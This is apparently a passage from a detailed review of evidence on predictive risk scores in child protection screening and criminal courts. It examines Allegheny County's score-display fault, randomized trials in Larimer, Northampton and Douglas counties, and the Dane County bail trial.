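The tool's effect on the total number of investigations depends on what would have happened without it. Comparing averages suggests a small reduction, from 48.2 percent of children screened in before the rollout to 46.2 percent afterward. But the rate had been falling before the rollout, and the decline stopped when the tool arrived. If the decline had continued at the same pace, the rate in spring 2018 would have been about ten points lower than it was. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince favor this second reading, but it requires extending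 a 19-month trend for almost two more years.

### Later evidence on the highest scores

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 in which staff could choose whether to investigate. The county had replaced its model twice by 2019, so they rescored every referral since January 2013 with the third version to make the scores comparable. They found that the rollout mainly increased screen-ins among referrals that scored 18 to 20. This agrees with Fogliato and colleagues, and both groups think the default to investigate was important. But Rittenhouse and colleagues' high-risk group does not exactly match the flagged referrals, because screeners had seen scores from older versions of the model.

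Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, have a stake in the result. The county hired them to build the tool, and both still work with the county and have interests in a data consulting company. The other studies also have some ties to the county or the tool's developers. Alexandra Chouldechova had earlier written with Vaithianathan about the tool's development, and she, De-Arteaga and Fogliato thank collaborators at the county in their 2020 paper.

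Rittenhouse and colleagues' control group was reports of abuse that Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate. The county screened in all of these before and after the rollout, so they can be used to check whether removals from home were changing for other reasons, but not to estimate how screening would have changed without the tool. Relative to this group, the share of referrals that led to a removal within three months barely changed for White children and fell by 1.6 percentage points for Black children, though the racial difference is only weakly significant. Investigating more high-scoring families apparently did not lead to more removals overall.

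The researchers also estimated how often screeners made mistakes. A false negative was a referral that staff screened out although a child was removed within six months. A false positive was a referral that staff screened in although no removal followed. A second definition of false positives counted referrals that staff screened in although investigators confirmed no allegation. The table gives each type of mistake as a percentage of all referrals in the group.

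| Outcome | Staff could choose: before | Staff could choose: after | Always investigated: before | Always investigated: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, child removed (White) | 1.5 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Screened out, child removed (Black) | 3.0 | 2.7 | – | – |
| Screened in, no removal (White) | 37.0 | 35.6 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| Screened in, no removal (Black) | 42.8 | 41.2 | 89.3 | 91.4 |
| Screened in, nothing confirmed (White) | 21.7 | 17.8 | 79.3 | 88.2 |
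| Screened in, nothing confirmed (Black) | 24.8 | 20.2 | 76.2 | 87.2 |

Both kinds of error became less common, which is hard to achieve just by investigating more or fewer families. Investigations that confirmed nothing showed the clearest improvement, because they fell where staff could choose whether to investigate and rose where staff could not.

The evidence on false negatives is weaker. The table implies that, among the reports that the county always investigated, removals within six months fell by about a quarter for White children and a fifth for Black children. False negatives fell by 22 and 11 percent, respectively. If courts were removing fewer children overall, false negatives would have fallen even without better screening. However, the same paper's regressions show no decline in removals within three months, and false negatives fell only among referrals with scores of 18 to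 20, where the tool had the most influence. In that group, investigations that did not lead to a removal became more common, as one would expect if staff were investigating more of these families.

This is more favorable than the 2019 finding that screening out had become no more accurate, and perhaps slightly less so. The two results are compatible because they use different outcomes. Second calls to the hotline within 60 days are common and often minor, so their number could stay the same even if staff missed fewer of the rare, dangerous cases that lead to a removal.

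Studies differ on whether racial gaps in screening narrowed after the tool was introduced. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced the 11-point gap in screen-in rates between referrals involving Black and White children by about 3 percentage points, and reduced the gap among referrals with the highest scores by 6 points. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of later work by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, also reports smaller racial differences after the tool and accompanying policy changes were introduced. Fogliato and colleagues, however, found a gap of 9 points both before and after the rollout.

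## What did screeners do when the displayed score was wrong?

Between August 2016 and December 2017, Allegheny County's screening tool displayed the wrong score on more than three-quarters of the referrals that researchers later examined. Most of the errors were small, and more than twice as many scores were too low as too high. Screeners did not simply follow the displayed scores. When the tool understated a family's risk, they investigated at least as often as they did for families with the same assessed score and a correct display. It is harder to tell whether the wrong scores influenced them at all, because the fault affected some kinds of families more than others.

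### The fault

The tool queried the county's databases in real time, and some queries returned false zeros, which could leave part of a family's history out of the calculation. After the county discovered the problem, the scores were recalculated to give the one each referral should have had, called the assessed score. The table compares the shown and assessed scores in the data that Fogliato and colleagues analyzed in 2022.

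| Referrals after the rollout | Score too low | Score correct | Score too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified for a flag, flag shown | 333 | 498 | 60 | 891 |
| Qualified for a flag, flag missing | 1,682 | 223 | 53 | 1,958 |
| Did not qualify, no flag shown | 3,820 | 1,730 | 2,506 | 8,056 |
| Did not qualify, flag shown by mistake | 1 | 7 | 33 | 41 |
| All | 5,836 | 2,458 | 2,652 | 10,946 |

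The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of referrals, too high in 24 percent and correct in 22 percent. Only about a tenth were off by more than five points, so roughly two-thirds were off by one to five. The errors affected flags more than scores because flags depended on a cutoff. For example, a removal score shown as 17 instead of 18 was off by only one point, but the referral lost its flag.

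Some mismatches arose because the county's records changed between the call and the recalculation, for example when staff identified a different person as the perpetrator. Fogliato and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

### What a wrong score can separate

When the display is correct, a high number and a troubled family history appear together, and an analyst cannot tell which one the screener responded to. A simple model makes the problem clear. Let *S* be the assessed score and *S̃* the shown score:

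log-odds of screening in = *a* + *bS* + *cS̃*

Here *b* measures the response to the family's actual record and *c* the response to the displayed score. If the two scores are always equal, we can estimate only the sum *b* + *c*, so we cannot distinguish a screener who relies only on the file (*c* = 0) from one who relies only on the displayed score (*b* = 0). Errors in the displayed score let us estimate *b* and *c* separately, provided that the errors are unrelated to other features of the case that screeners can see.

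In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared referrals with the same shown score, which tests whether screeners used anything besides the display. The 2022 regression relied mainly on comparing referrals with the same assessed score, which tests whether the display itself had any effect.

### Scores that were too low

An error of omission is a failure to act because a machine gave no warning. In Allegheny County, a screener would make this error by closing a worrying referral because the displayed score was low.

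De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners' decisions followed the assessed score more closely than the shown one, although screeners had never seen the assessed score. Among referrals with a shown score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose shown score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. They also screened in about 30 percent of referrals with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores.

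These results rule out blind deference, since screeners who simply followed the display would have treated referrals with the same displayed score alike. But screeners may not have noticed the errors. They could still see the correct history in the county's databases, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so a screener who never looked at the score would have avoided its errors just as successfully. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, a 2023 paper, offers some reason to think that screeners discounted the tool. It cites an earlier study in which they called the tool unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, though that study may not have concerned this particular fault.

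The gap between 30 and 60 percent is also suspiciously large. It is about 1.25 in log-odds, but one point of assessed score corresponded to only 0.064 before the rollout, so the scores would have to differ by about 20 points to explain the gap alone. Some of these referrals should have carried a flag, which accounts for part of the gap, but they may also have differed from the others in ways the score did not measure.

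The 2022 regression compares referrals with the same assessed score. It includes the terms for the rollout and adds one for each kind of error. The table gives the estimates with 95 percent confidence intervals. The last column comes from a separate regression on investigated referrals, which estimates how likely the county was to accept the family for services or reopen a closed case.

| Error | Effect on log-odds of screening in | Odds multiplied by | Effect on log-odds of further action |
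|---|---|---|---|
| Score too low | 0.530 (0.419 to 0.642) | 1.70 | 1.015 (0.850 to 1.181) |
| Score too high | 0.174 (0.071 to 0.277) | 1.19 | 0.203 (−0.033 to 0.439) |
| Flag missing | −0.220 (−0.364 to −0.077) | 0.80 | 0.125 (−0.084 to 0.334) |
| Flag shown by mistake | 0.721 (−0.021 to 1.464) | 2.06 | −1.445 (−2.550 to −0.334) |

Referrals with understated scores had a higher chance of investigation, the opposite of what we would expect if low scores reassured screeners. A referral with a 50 percent chance of investigation under a correct score would have had a 63 percent chance under one that was too low.

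### Why did understated scores go with more investigations?

One explanation is that screeners saw the risk for themselves in the call and the records. This can explain why a low displayed score did not deter them, but not why they investigated these families more often than others with the same assessed score. The assessed score already includes the correct history, so if screeners had only replaced the faulty number with the true record, the estimated difference would be about zero. To investigate these families more often, they would have had to overcompensate or respond to something the score left out.

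The other explanation is that the fault affected families who differed in some way that mattered to screeners. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by training two models to predict the size of the error from the other data on each referral. Both models did substantially better than guessing, so the errors were not random. Because false zeros could only replace real entries, a family whose score was too low tended to have something specific on file, such as an earlier case. But a family with a correct score might have reached the same total through age or other characteristics.

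Later outcomes seem to support this second explanation. Among screened-in referrals, those with an understated score had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to further action as those with a correct score. Investigators never saw the score, so they cannot have been reacting to it. Screeners probably hadn't picked out only the most serious of the referrals with understated scores, because they screened in a larger share of them. But the measure of further action is more likely to count families with a history, because it includes reopening a closed case. Those are also the families whose records the fault could erase.

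Fogliato and colleagues also do not discuss the possibility that the decision to investigate caused some of the apparent errors. An investigation generates new information about the adults in a household. If some of it entered the records used for the recalculation, it could have raised the assessed score and made the original display look too low. Such changes may be small, but the regression gives a one-point error the same weight as a ten-point error. Analysts could check for this by counting only the errors that came from false zeros.

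Whatever the cause, the 0.530 combines any effect of the display on decisions with the differences between families, so it doesn't estimate the display's effect alone. Those differences must be large enough to outweigh any reassurance screeners took from the low numbers.

### Referrals that lost their flag

The missing flags help explain the rollout's largest effect, an increase of 1.170 in log-odds for referrals that qualified for a flag. Qualifying referrals whose flag was not displayed lost only 0.220 of this increase, or about a fifth. They would have lost all of it if the displayed flag had caused the whole increase. The confidence interval for this loss runs from 7 to 31 percent of the increase, and the estimate is about a third in a version of the model with flexible curves.

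In 86 percent of referrals with a missing flag, the displayed score was also too low, which adds 0.530. Together, the two estimates give a rise of 0.310, so referrals with both errors were more likely to lead to an investigation than if everything had displayed correctly. For a referral with an assessed score of 19, the two errors raise the chance from the figure of about 76 percent calculated earlier to 81 percent.

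This is consistent with the raw data, in which staff screened in qualifying referrals at about the same rate with and without the flag, because many referrals with a flag also had understated scores. Given each group's mix of errors, the estimates add nearly the same amount to the log-odds of screening in, on average 0.24 for referrals without the flag and 0.21 for those with it.

Hidden differences between families could have masked a large effect of the flag, but this seems unlikely. For the flag to have caused the entire increase, referrals without it would have needed some other feature that raised their log-odds of investigation by 0.95, multiplying the odds by about 2.6, in addition to the 0.530 already associated with low scores. The fault would have had to select such extreme cases from a group that was already at high risk. The flag may still have had a moderate effect that these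 differences partly hid.

The same data allow a cleaner test of the flag's effect. In 223 referrals the score was correct but the flag was missing, which could happen because the flag depended only on the removal model. In another 498, both were correct. Screeners saw the correct score in both groups, so comparing the groups' screening rates would come closer to isolating the effect of the flag. If the flag accounted for the full 1.170, removing it would lower a 77 percent screening rate to about 51 percent, a drop that would be easy to detect in samples of this size. Fogliato and colleagues do not report the rates for these two groups.

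De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that screening rates for qualifying referrals hardly varied with the shown score, and that staff were just as likely to investigate when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because screeners did not see the removal score separately. The number on the screen could still have been high if the other model gave a high score.

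### Scores that were too high

An error of commission is acting on a wrong output, such as investigating a family because the tool overstated its risk. The estimate of 0.174 for overstated scores is consistent with such errors, but it is small and would raise a 50 percent chance of investigation to 54 percent. If these extra investigations had been unwarranted, fewer of them should have led to further action, but that did not happen. Fogliato and colleagues therefore see little evidence of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite signs that it is wrong. Their argument is weaker for referrals with low assessed scores, where overstated scores were associated with a larger increase in screening.

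The two papers compare mistaken flags with different groups of referrals, so their findings seem to disagree. In 2020, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that staff screened in 57 percent of referrals with a mistaken flag, compared with 66 percent of all referrals that displayed a flag. They concluded that people were more likely to override the tool when it was wrong. The 2022 regression compares mistaken flags with unflagged referrals that had the same assessed score. Its estimates for a mistaken flag and an overstated score add up to 0.895, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of investigation to 71 percent. Screeners may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still investigated some families because of a mistaken flag.

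Investigations that followed a mistaken flag were less likely to lead to further action, which fits this account if the flag had led staff to pursue weaker cases. But the 2022 data contain only 41 mistaken flags, and the combined estimate of 0.895 has a *p*-value of 0.02, which misses the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set. The gap between 57 and 66 percent is also uncertain, because with about 40 referrals the margin of error around 57 percent would be 15 points.

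The tool's design may explain why mistaken flags appeared to have more effect than missing ones. The approval rule made it harder to close a flagged referral, so a missing flag removed a pressure to investigate. But no rule at the time made it harder to investigate a family with a low score.

Agreement with the assessed score is also an imperfect measure of a good decision, so a screener who departed from both the assessed score and the shown one was not necessarily making a mistake. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, used recalculated scores to compare workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. In their original data, the tool was right for 51.0 percent of children and workers for 46.5 percent. The county then sent them new data and advised them to exclude different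 referrals. With those changes, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which was more accurate.

### Arithmetic mistakes in Maryland sentencing

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used human errors to study a similar question. In Maryland, a worksheet converts facts about the offense and the defendant's record into a recommended sentence, which the judge may reject. About a tenth of the recommendations were miscalculated, so the researchers could compare the sentence a judge imposed with both the recommendation on the worksheet and the correctly calculated one.

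For drug offenses, the direct effect of the recommendation was about half the overall association between recommendations and sentences. Suppose sentences normally rise by six months for each extra year recommended. A year added by mistake would then raise them by about three months. The other three months reflect what judges would have done anyway, because the offenses they consider more serious tend to be those with longer recommended sentences.

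For violent offenses, judges discounted a recommendation by about half when it was too high, but responded more strongly to one that was too low. The researchers found no evidence of a direct effect for property offenses, and suggest that judges knew these cases well enough not to need the recommendation.

The Maryland pattern is almost the reverse of the one in Allegheny County, where low scores had no visible effect and mistaken flags may have had a substantial one. Maryland's worksheet produced a recommended sentence, which an error could make harsher or more lenient. In Allegheny, a score came with no recommendation unless it triggered a flag, and the flag favored only investigation. Arithmetic errors are also less likely to be related to the defendant than false zeros are to a family's history, although complicated cases may produce more arithmetic errors. The Maryland study is therefore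 better evidence of how much a wrong recommendation changes a decision.

### What small errors can reveal

Even if Allegheny's errors had been random, most were too small to reveal a moderate influence on screeners. Suppose each displayed point added 0.05 to the log-odds of investigation, nearly as much as the increase associated with each point of the assessed score before the rollout. A score two points too low would then reduce a 50 percent chance of investigation by only 2.5 percentage points. Comparing all 5,836 understated scores with the 2,458 correct ones could reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 percentage points or more. The comparison could therefore miss an influence strong enough to matter across the whole scale.

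We learn even less from small errors if people attend only to extreme scores. Eiermann and colleagues found that child welfare workers in Douglas County did this, disregarding scores in the middle of the range. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, showing them 9 instead of 11 would not have affected their decisions, but a 9 in place of a 19 might have affected them a great deal.

Errors of more than five points affected roughly 1,100 referrals. Under the same assumption, an eight-point error would shift a 50 percent chance of investigation by about 10 percentage points, which could be detected in a sample of that size. But the fault presumably understated scores most for families with the most history to erase, whom screeners had other reasons to investigate.

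## What do randomized trials in child protection find when scores are hidden from a control group?

Researchers have run randomized trials in three American child protection agencies, showing the risk score for some cases and hiding it for others. In Larimer County, Colorado, access to the score did not noticeably change how many families staff investigated or how closely their decisions followed the score, but fewer children later went to hospital with injuries. In Northampton County, access led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. In Douglas County, Colorado, access slightly shortened the work on each referral.

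Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the two groups, which removes the main doubt about the natural experiments. It also lets researchers study outcomes further from the screening decision, such as children's injuries. An agency's own records are a poor measure of whether children are safer, because an agency that investigates more families will find more abuse even if its judgment has not improved. Hospital records are more independent, since doctors do not know whether a screening team saw a score. But injuries have many causes, so any effect of a score on them is likely to be small, and without random assignment, other differences between the groups could easily explain a small effect.

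### The Larimer County trial

Grimon and Mills ran the Colorado trial described earlier, in a county that Allegheny County DHS identifies as Larimer. It lasted from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. About 170 workers rotated through the three or four teams of about six people that met each weekday morning. After hearing the caller's account, someone on the team looked up the referral in the tool. The screen showed a score for every child in treatment-group families, with the highest displayed most prominently, and no scores for control-group families. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a response.

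The table gives the main results from the February 2026 version of the paper. The averages for investigations and discussion time cover both groups, and the others cover only the control group.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of access to the score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened in for investigation | 30% | +0.1 points | 2.1 |
| Discussion time | 20 minutes | −1.0 minute | 0.9 |
| Harm index | 0 | −0.050 | 0.025 |
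| Injury admissions per child | 0.16 | −0.034 | 0.019 |
| Any hospital visit | 41% | −0.5 points | 1.7 |
| Any later referral | 61% | −1.8 points | 2.0 |
| Any removal from home | 3.5% | +0.3 points | 0.7 |

The harm index combines counts of hospital visits that can point to abuse or neglect, including emergency visits, injuries, diagnoses of maltreatment, and visits that routine care could have prevented, such as some asthma attacks. Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days after the referral because an investigation can send a child to a doctor. One unit of the index is a standard deviation in the control group. According to the January 2025 version, children in this group whom the agency removed from home scored 0.34 higher than the others, so a fall of 0.050 is about 15 percent of that gap.

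Injury admissions fell by 21 percent. Cancer visits and lower-priority visits did not fall, which suggests that parents had not simply become warier of hospitals.

When teams could not see the score, their decisions were only weakly related to it, and showing them the score hardly changed that relationship. The trial could still have missed a moderate change in the number of investigations, because the standard error was 2.1 points and the true effect could be a fall or a rise of up to about 4 points.

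### How injuries could fall without a steeper gradient

A score gradient measures how many children staff investigate at each level of risk, but not which ones. Suppose workers investigate 35 of 100 high-score children and 25 of 100 low-score children, whether or not they can see the scores. Thirty of the high-score children and ten of the low-score children are in danger. Without the scores, workers investigate 15 of the endangered high-score children and 5 of the endangered low-score children. With the scores, they investigate 20 and 7. The gradient is 0.10 both times, but the number of endangered children whom nobody investigates falls from 20 to 13.

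Grimon and Mills believe something like this happened in Larimer. The tool had already summed up each family's past contact with the agency, so teams could give more thought to what it left out, above all the new allegation. In the January 2025 version, they support this explanation with four tests of whether the score led teams to better choices:

- Among children whom teams screened out, the harm index was 0.074 lower when the score had been available (standard error 0.039). Nobody investigated these children after that referral in either group, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognizing which families they could safely leave alone.
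- Investigators found earlier injuries on 6 percent of the children they visited in the control group and on about 11 percent in the treatment group. They did not normally see the score, so it should not have made them look harder.
- Among children with scores of 16 to 20, access to the score shifted investigations toward those with more hospital visits in the previous six months, although teams could not see medical records. This result is only weakly significant.
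- Investigations also shifted toward children for whom a separate statistical model predicted more harm. This is the statistically strongest of the four results.

Among children with a score of 20, those whom teams screened out went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 above average in the control group and about 0.1 above average in the treatment group. Teams did not investigate more of these children when they could see the score, but they seem to have chosen better which ones to investigate. The comparison has a *p*-value of 0.07 and covers a small group.

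The teams' notes are weaker evidence. Grimon and Mills counted words in them and found that access to the score raised mentions of several children or of custody by 4 percentage points, from 59 percent, and words about timing by 4 points, from 65 percent. But the tool lists every child separately, so a note-taker may have mentioned siblings just to record their scores. The list of timing words includes both "past" and "prior" and "new" and "current," so an increase in the total does not show that teams shifted their attention from the family's history to the present allegation.

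### A model of better judgment

Grimon and Mills also set out a formal model, in which a worker sees a noisy signal *m* of a child's true risk *r*:

*m* = *r* + *ε*

The worker's best estimate of the risk is a weighted average of the signal and the average risk *α* among all children:

estimate = (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*, where *γ* = Var(*r*) / (Var(*r*) + Var(*ε*))

The weight *γ* is higher when the signal is more reliable. If true risk and noise each have variance 1, *γ* is one half and the variance of the worker's errors is 0.50. If the score helps the team read the case and halves the variance of the noise, *γ* rises to two thirds and the error variance falls to 0.33. In the model, only underestimates harm children and large ones do disproportionate damage, so less noise means less harm.

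The effect on the gradient depends on what kind of noise the score removes, which is left open in the model. In Larimer, children with higher scores later suffered more harm, so if workers became better at judging risk in general, their decisions should also have followed the score more closely. In the numerical example, the gradient would become about 15 percent steeper. The trial could easily have missed an increase of that size, because the gradient in Larimer was shallow to begin with. A completely flat response would mean that workers improved only on the parts of risk that the score does not measure.

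The explanation also requires investigations to protect children. If the whole benefit came through the 30 percent of children whom staff investigated, an average fall of 0.050 across all children means that each investigation prevented about 0.17 more harm when the team had the score (0.050 ÷ 0.30). That is half the gap between children whom the agency removed and those it did not. It is a large effect for a visit, since the agency took no further action for about three-quarters of the children it investigated. A visit might still prompt parents or relatives to act, and the true effect on harm could be much smaller than 0.050. Grimon and Mills looked for changes in other services, such as voluntary help and referrals to the police, but found none that could explain the improvement.

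### How secure is the Larimer result?

The conclusions have changed with the data and the sample. Halfway through the trial, Grimon and Mills reported in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making* that the score seemed to improve the targeting of visits. By the time of the American Economic Association's 2024 conference session *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, they had found that, surprisingly, teams with the score investigated more low-risk children and fewer high-risk ones. Later versions find no such change.

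| Version | Fall in injury admissions | Children in the injury analysis | Response to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midway through the trial | – | – | Better targeting |
| January 2024 | 32% | – | Gradient shallower |
| January 2025 | 29% | 3,431 | No clear change |
| February 2026 | 21% | 4,681 | No clear change |

The shallower gradient disappeared after Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose referrals had gone to overflow teams. Notes confirmed that these teams never consulted the tool. Removing the children is reasonable, because a score that nobody opened cannot have changed a decision, and a family's random assignment should not have affected which team it went to. But the same reasoning implies that the difference among these 544 children was due to chance, and it was enough to produce a finding that the researchers then tried to explain.

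The estimated reduction in injuries dropped from 29 to 21 percent when the analysis expanded from children referred in the trial's first year to the full sample. Grimon and Mills had preferred the first-year group because it allowed more time for injuries to appear before the trial ended and teams could see everyone's score. The reason is sensible, but they had not planned the restriction in advance. With the full sample, the *p*-value for injuries rose from about 0.01 to 0.068. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 percent.

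The *p*-value for the harm index is 0.046, but other reasonable analysis choices can put it above or below the usual 0.05 threshold. It is 0.027 if the analysis leaves out the first 60 days after the referral and 0.10 if it counts each relevant hospital visit only once. When the index records only whether a child had each kind of visit, not how many, the estimated effect is −0.038 with a standard error of 0.032, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

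The last result suggests that a small number of children with many visits account for most of the effect. In the January 2025 version, 1.6 percent of the control group fell in the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, and access to the score lowered this by 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 20 children. Their index values ranged from 2.6 to 29. If these children averaged 5, moving 1.1 percent of the sample from 5 to the average would lower the overall index by 0.055, almost the whole effect of 0.061 in that version. Preventing extreme harm may be the most valuable thing a screening team can do, but an estimate that depends on about 20 children is fragile. Grimon and Mills' calculation that the tool saved the public $1.25 million, compared with costs of about $280,000 over two years, depends on the same children.

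The researchers' original plan, in a public register of economics experiments called the AEA RCT Registry, listed many primary outcomes, from the number of characters teams typed to children's test scores. In September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital records arrived, the researchers specified which kinds of visits they would study. This makes it less likely that they picked diagnoses to suit the results, although they did not specify how to combine the visits into an index. The original plan also included a group of cases in which teams would see an explanation of the family's risk factors without the score. The agency's partner asked the researchers to drop this group, so they cannot separate the effect of showing the score from the effect of showing a summary of the family's history.

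The random assignment also had faults. The tool's developers, who ran the assignment, accidentally overwrote some families' groups in the first months, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children. The developers' correction introduced another error. When a child had no recorded mother, the system assigned each sibling separately and showed the whole family's scores if any sibling landed in the treatment group. A family with three siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills adjust for the number of siblings, which should correct the imbalance. Another 80 children switched from the control group to the treatment group partway through. Under the extreme assumption that these children had no harmful hospital visits, the effect on the index falls to −0.041, with a *p*-value of 0.10.

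The trial is fairly good evidence that showing the score did not make children less safe. The evidence that it made them safer is promising but much less certain, and the 21 percent figure is too imprecise to predict the effect in another county.

The evidence on race is similarly limited, as the sample included only 170 Black children. In the control group, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, and access to the score nearly eliminated this gap. Allegheny County DHS credits the Larimer tool with halving the overall gap in screening, but the estimated reduction is 13 percentage points with a standard error of 11. The test that Grimon and Mills registered in advance, which uses the full range of scores, is also inconclusive.

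### More placements in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by the economists E. Jason Baron, Arkadev Ghosh and Richard Lombardo, reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received the score with the usual case records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. The study's subtitle mentions investigations, and its main outcomes are placements and services, so supervisors probably used the score after the agency had opened an investigation, later than the Larimer teams did.

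Access to the score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, as one would expect if supervisors acted on the score. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

The fall in later reports is encouraging, but it measures safety less directly than hospital injuries do. A child in foster care spends less time with the parents, so neighbors and teachers have fewer occasions to report them. Reports may have fallen because children were better protected, but they would also fall if some of the additional placements were unnecessary. Placement can itself harm a child, and a count of maltreatment reports would not include most of that harm.

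Northampton's placement results do not clearly conflict with Larimer's. In Larimer, 3.5 percent of children in the control group were later removed from home, and the estimated effect was an increase of 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. The true effect could be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about half. Larimer's small fall in later referrals is also too uncertain to contradict the fall in Northampton.

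### Time savings in Douglas County

Douglas County's trial lasted a year, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. The economist Maria Fitzpatrick and her colleagues Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated the trial, studying investigations, repeat referrals, foster placements and how long decisions took.

Allegheny County DHS, citing a 2023 draft, reports that the researchers estimated the tool cut processing time by about 5 percent per referral. The estimated saving in Larimer was also 5 percent (one minute in 20), although it could be due to chance. Savings this small are plausible because teams still have to read the family's history to understand a score, and they spend most of the meeting on the new allegation. Shorter discussions aren't necessarily better, so the time saved doesn't show whether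 the tool improved decisions.

The effect on investigations is less clear. Grimon and Mills cite a 2022 draft of the Douglas County study as an example of workers responding to an algorithm by intervening more, or by replacing one kind of intervention with another. They found neither response in Larimer County. Transcripts of Douglas County meetings suggest that teams seldom reversed a decision because of a score, so any effect on the overall rate of investigation was probably small.

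The trial's design made small effects hard to detect. Instead of assigning families, the county assigned whole teams for a day at a time, so every referral that a team reviewed that day had a visible score or none did. Decisions in the same meeting tend to resemble each other, because the same people make them, perhaps with the same number of investigators free that week. Ten decisions from one meeting therefore provide less information than ten from separate meetings. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

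1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *k* is the number of referrals per meeting and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions in the same meeting.

Suppose a county of this kind reviewed 2,000 referrals in a year, five per meeting, with an investigation rate of 40 percent and a correlation of 0.05 between decisions made in the same meeting. Assignment by day would raise the variance by a factor of 1.2, and the trial would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in the investigation rate only if the change was about 7 percentage points or larger. The main reason for this limit is the small number of referrals, though assignment by day makes it somewhat worse.

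### Stage and setting

The score could probably influence decisions more in Northampton than in Larimer because of when staff saw it. Colorado law ties the screening decision to the new allegation, whereas a supervisor deciding how closely to watch an open case has more freedom to act on risk alone. But the supervisor may also have more facts to weigh against the score, which could limit its influence. The stage of the decision therefore does not fully predict the result.

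Northampton relied on individual supervisors, while Larimer relied on teams. In a team, someone who wants to act on a score has to persuade colleagues who may have noticed something else in the call. This could weaken the score's direct effect while encouraging a fuller discussion, as Grimon and Mills believe happened. They found that larger teams may have benefited more from the tool, but the differences were too uncertain to support a conclusion, and team size was not randomly assigned. No trial has assigned the same kind of case to both individuals and teams, so this explanation remains untested.

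The counties also used different tools and served different populations. Three trials are too few to show how much each of these differences affected the results.

### When the same workers handle both groups

Larimer's teams discussed treatment and control families in the same meeting, which could bias the results in either direction. As with the judge in Dane County, workers may have applied what they learned from the scores to families without them, and the trial would then understate the tool's effect. But if families with scores took up more of the team's attention, the control group might have received worse decisions than it would have without the trial, and the difference between the groups would overstate the benefit.

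Grimon and Mills tested for spillovers by comparing days when many of the other families had visible scores with days when few did. Control families fared no worse on days with many visible scores. A typical increase in the share of other families with scores changed the control families' harm index by 0.001, but the standard error was 0.020, so the true change could be close to 0.04 in either direction. That is nearly as large as the main result, so the test rules out only large spillovers within a day.

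It would also miss lessons that workers carried from one month to the next. If the control group was catching up through such lessons, the benefit should have faded over time, so the researchers divided the first-year sample into three periods and compared them. They found no sign of fading, but each period included only about 1,100 children, too few to measure an effect that is uncertain even in the full sample. The check would also miss lessons that workers learned during a pilot phase, before the trial began.

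Assigning teams by day, as Douglas County did, keeps scores out of control meetings, but workers still remember what they have learned in other meetings. A family that is reported again may also change groups, because its status depends on which team reviews the call. If each call has an even chance of going to either group, half of the control families on a second call would have had a visible score on the first. If that score changed what happened to the family, comparisons of later referrals and foster placements would mix the effects of both conditions. This design is therefore better for measuring immediate decisions and discussion time, while Larimer's, in which each household kept its status throughout the trial, is better for measuring injuries months later.

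A third option is to randomize workers instead of cases, so that some staff see scores for months and others never do. This would prevent workers from applying lessons from the tool to control cases, if the two groups did not mix. But it would require many teams to average out differences in judgment between them. Larimer's 170 workers could have formed only about 14 fixed teams per group.

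## Do judges and parole boards decide differently when they are given a score?

Three American studies compare court or parole decisions made with a risk score to decisions made without one. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials required cash bail about as often with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) as without it. But with the PSA, they required bail more often when the tool recommended it, and probably less often when it did not. In Pennsylvania, forecasts seem to have changed which inmates the parole board released, but not how many. In Travis County, Texas, introducing scores led judges to release more people without payment, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

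### How the Dane County trial worked

Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab ran the trial with Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues call it the first real-world randomized trial of algorithmic risk scores with judges, although experiments in Manhattan and Philadelphia had tested bail guidelines decades earlier. Commissioners hold the county's first appearance hearings, and the published papers refer to them as judges.

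Commissioners received a printout only in even-numbered cases. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) write in the trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, that they chose this simple rule because staff sometimes learned only moments before a session who would appear, and any confusion over the assignment could have kept someone in jail longer.

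Staff gave copies of the printout to the prosecutor and the defense lawyer as well as the commissioner, who often encouraged the lawyers to refer to it or to explain why they wanted something different. The commissioner ordinarily ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one, so the printout could have changed a decision by changing what the prosecutor asked for. The lawyers usually received it only minutes before the session, which probably limited this effect.

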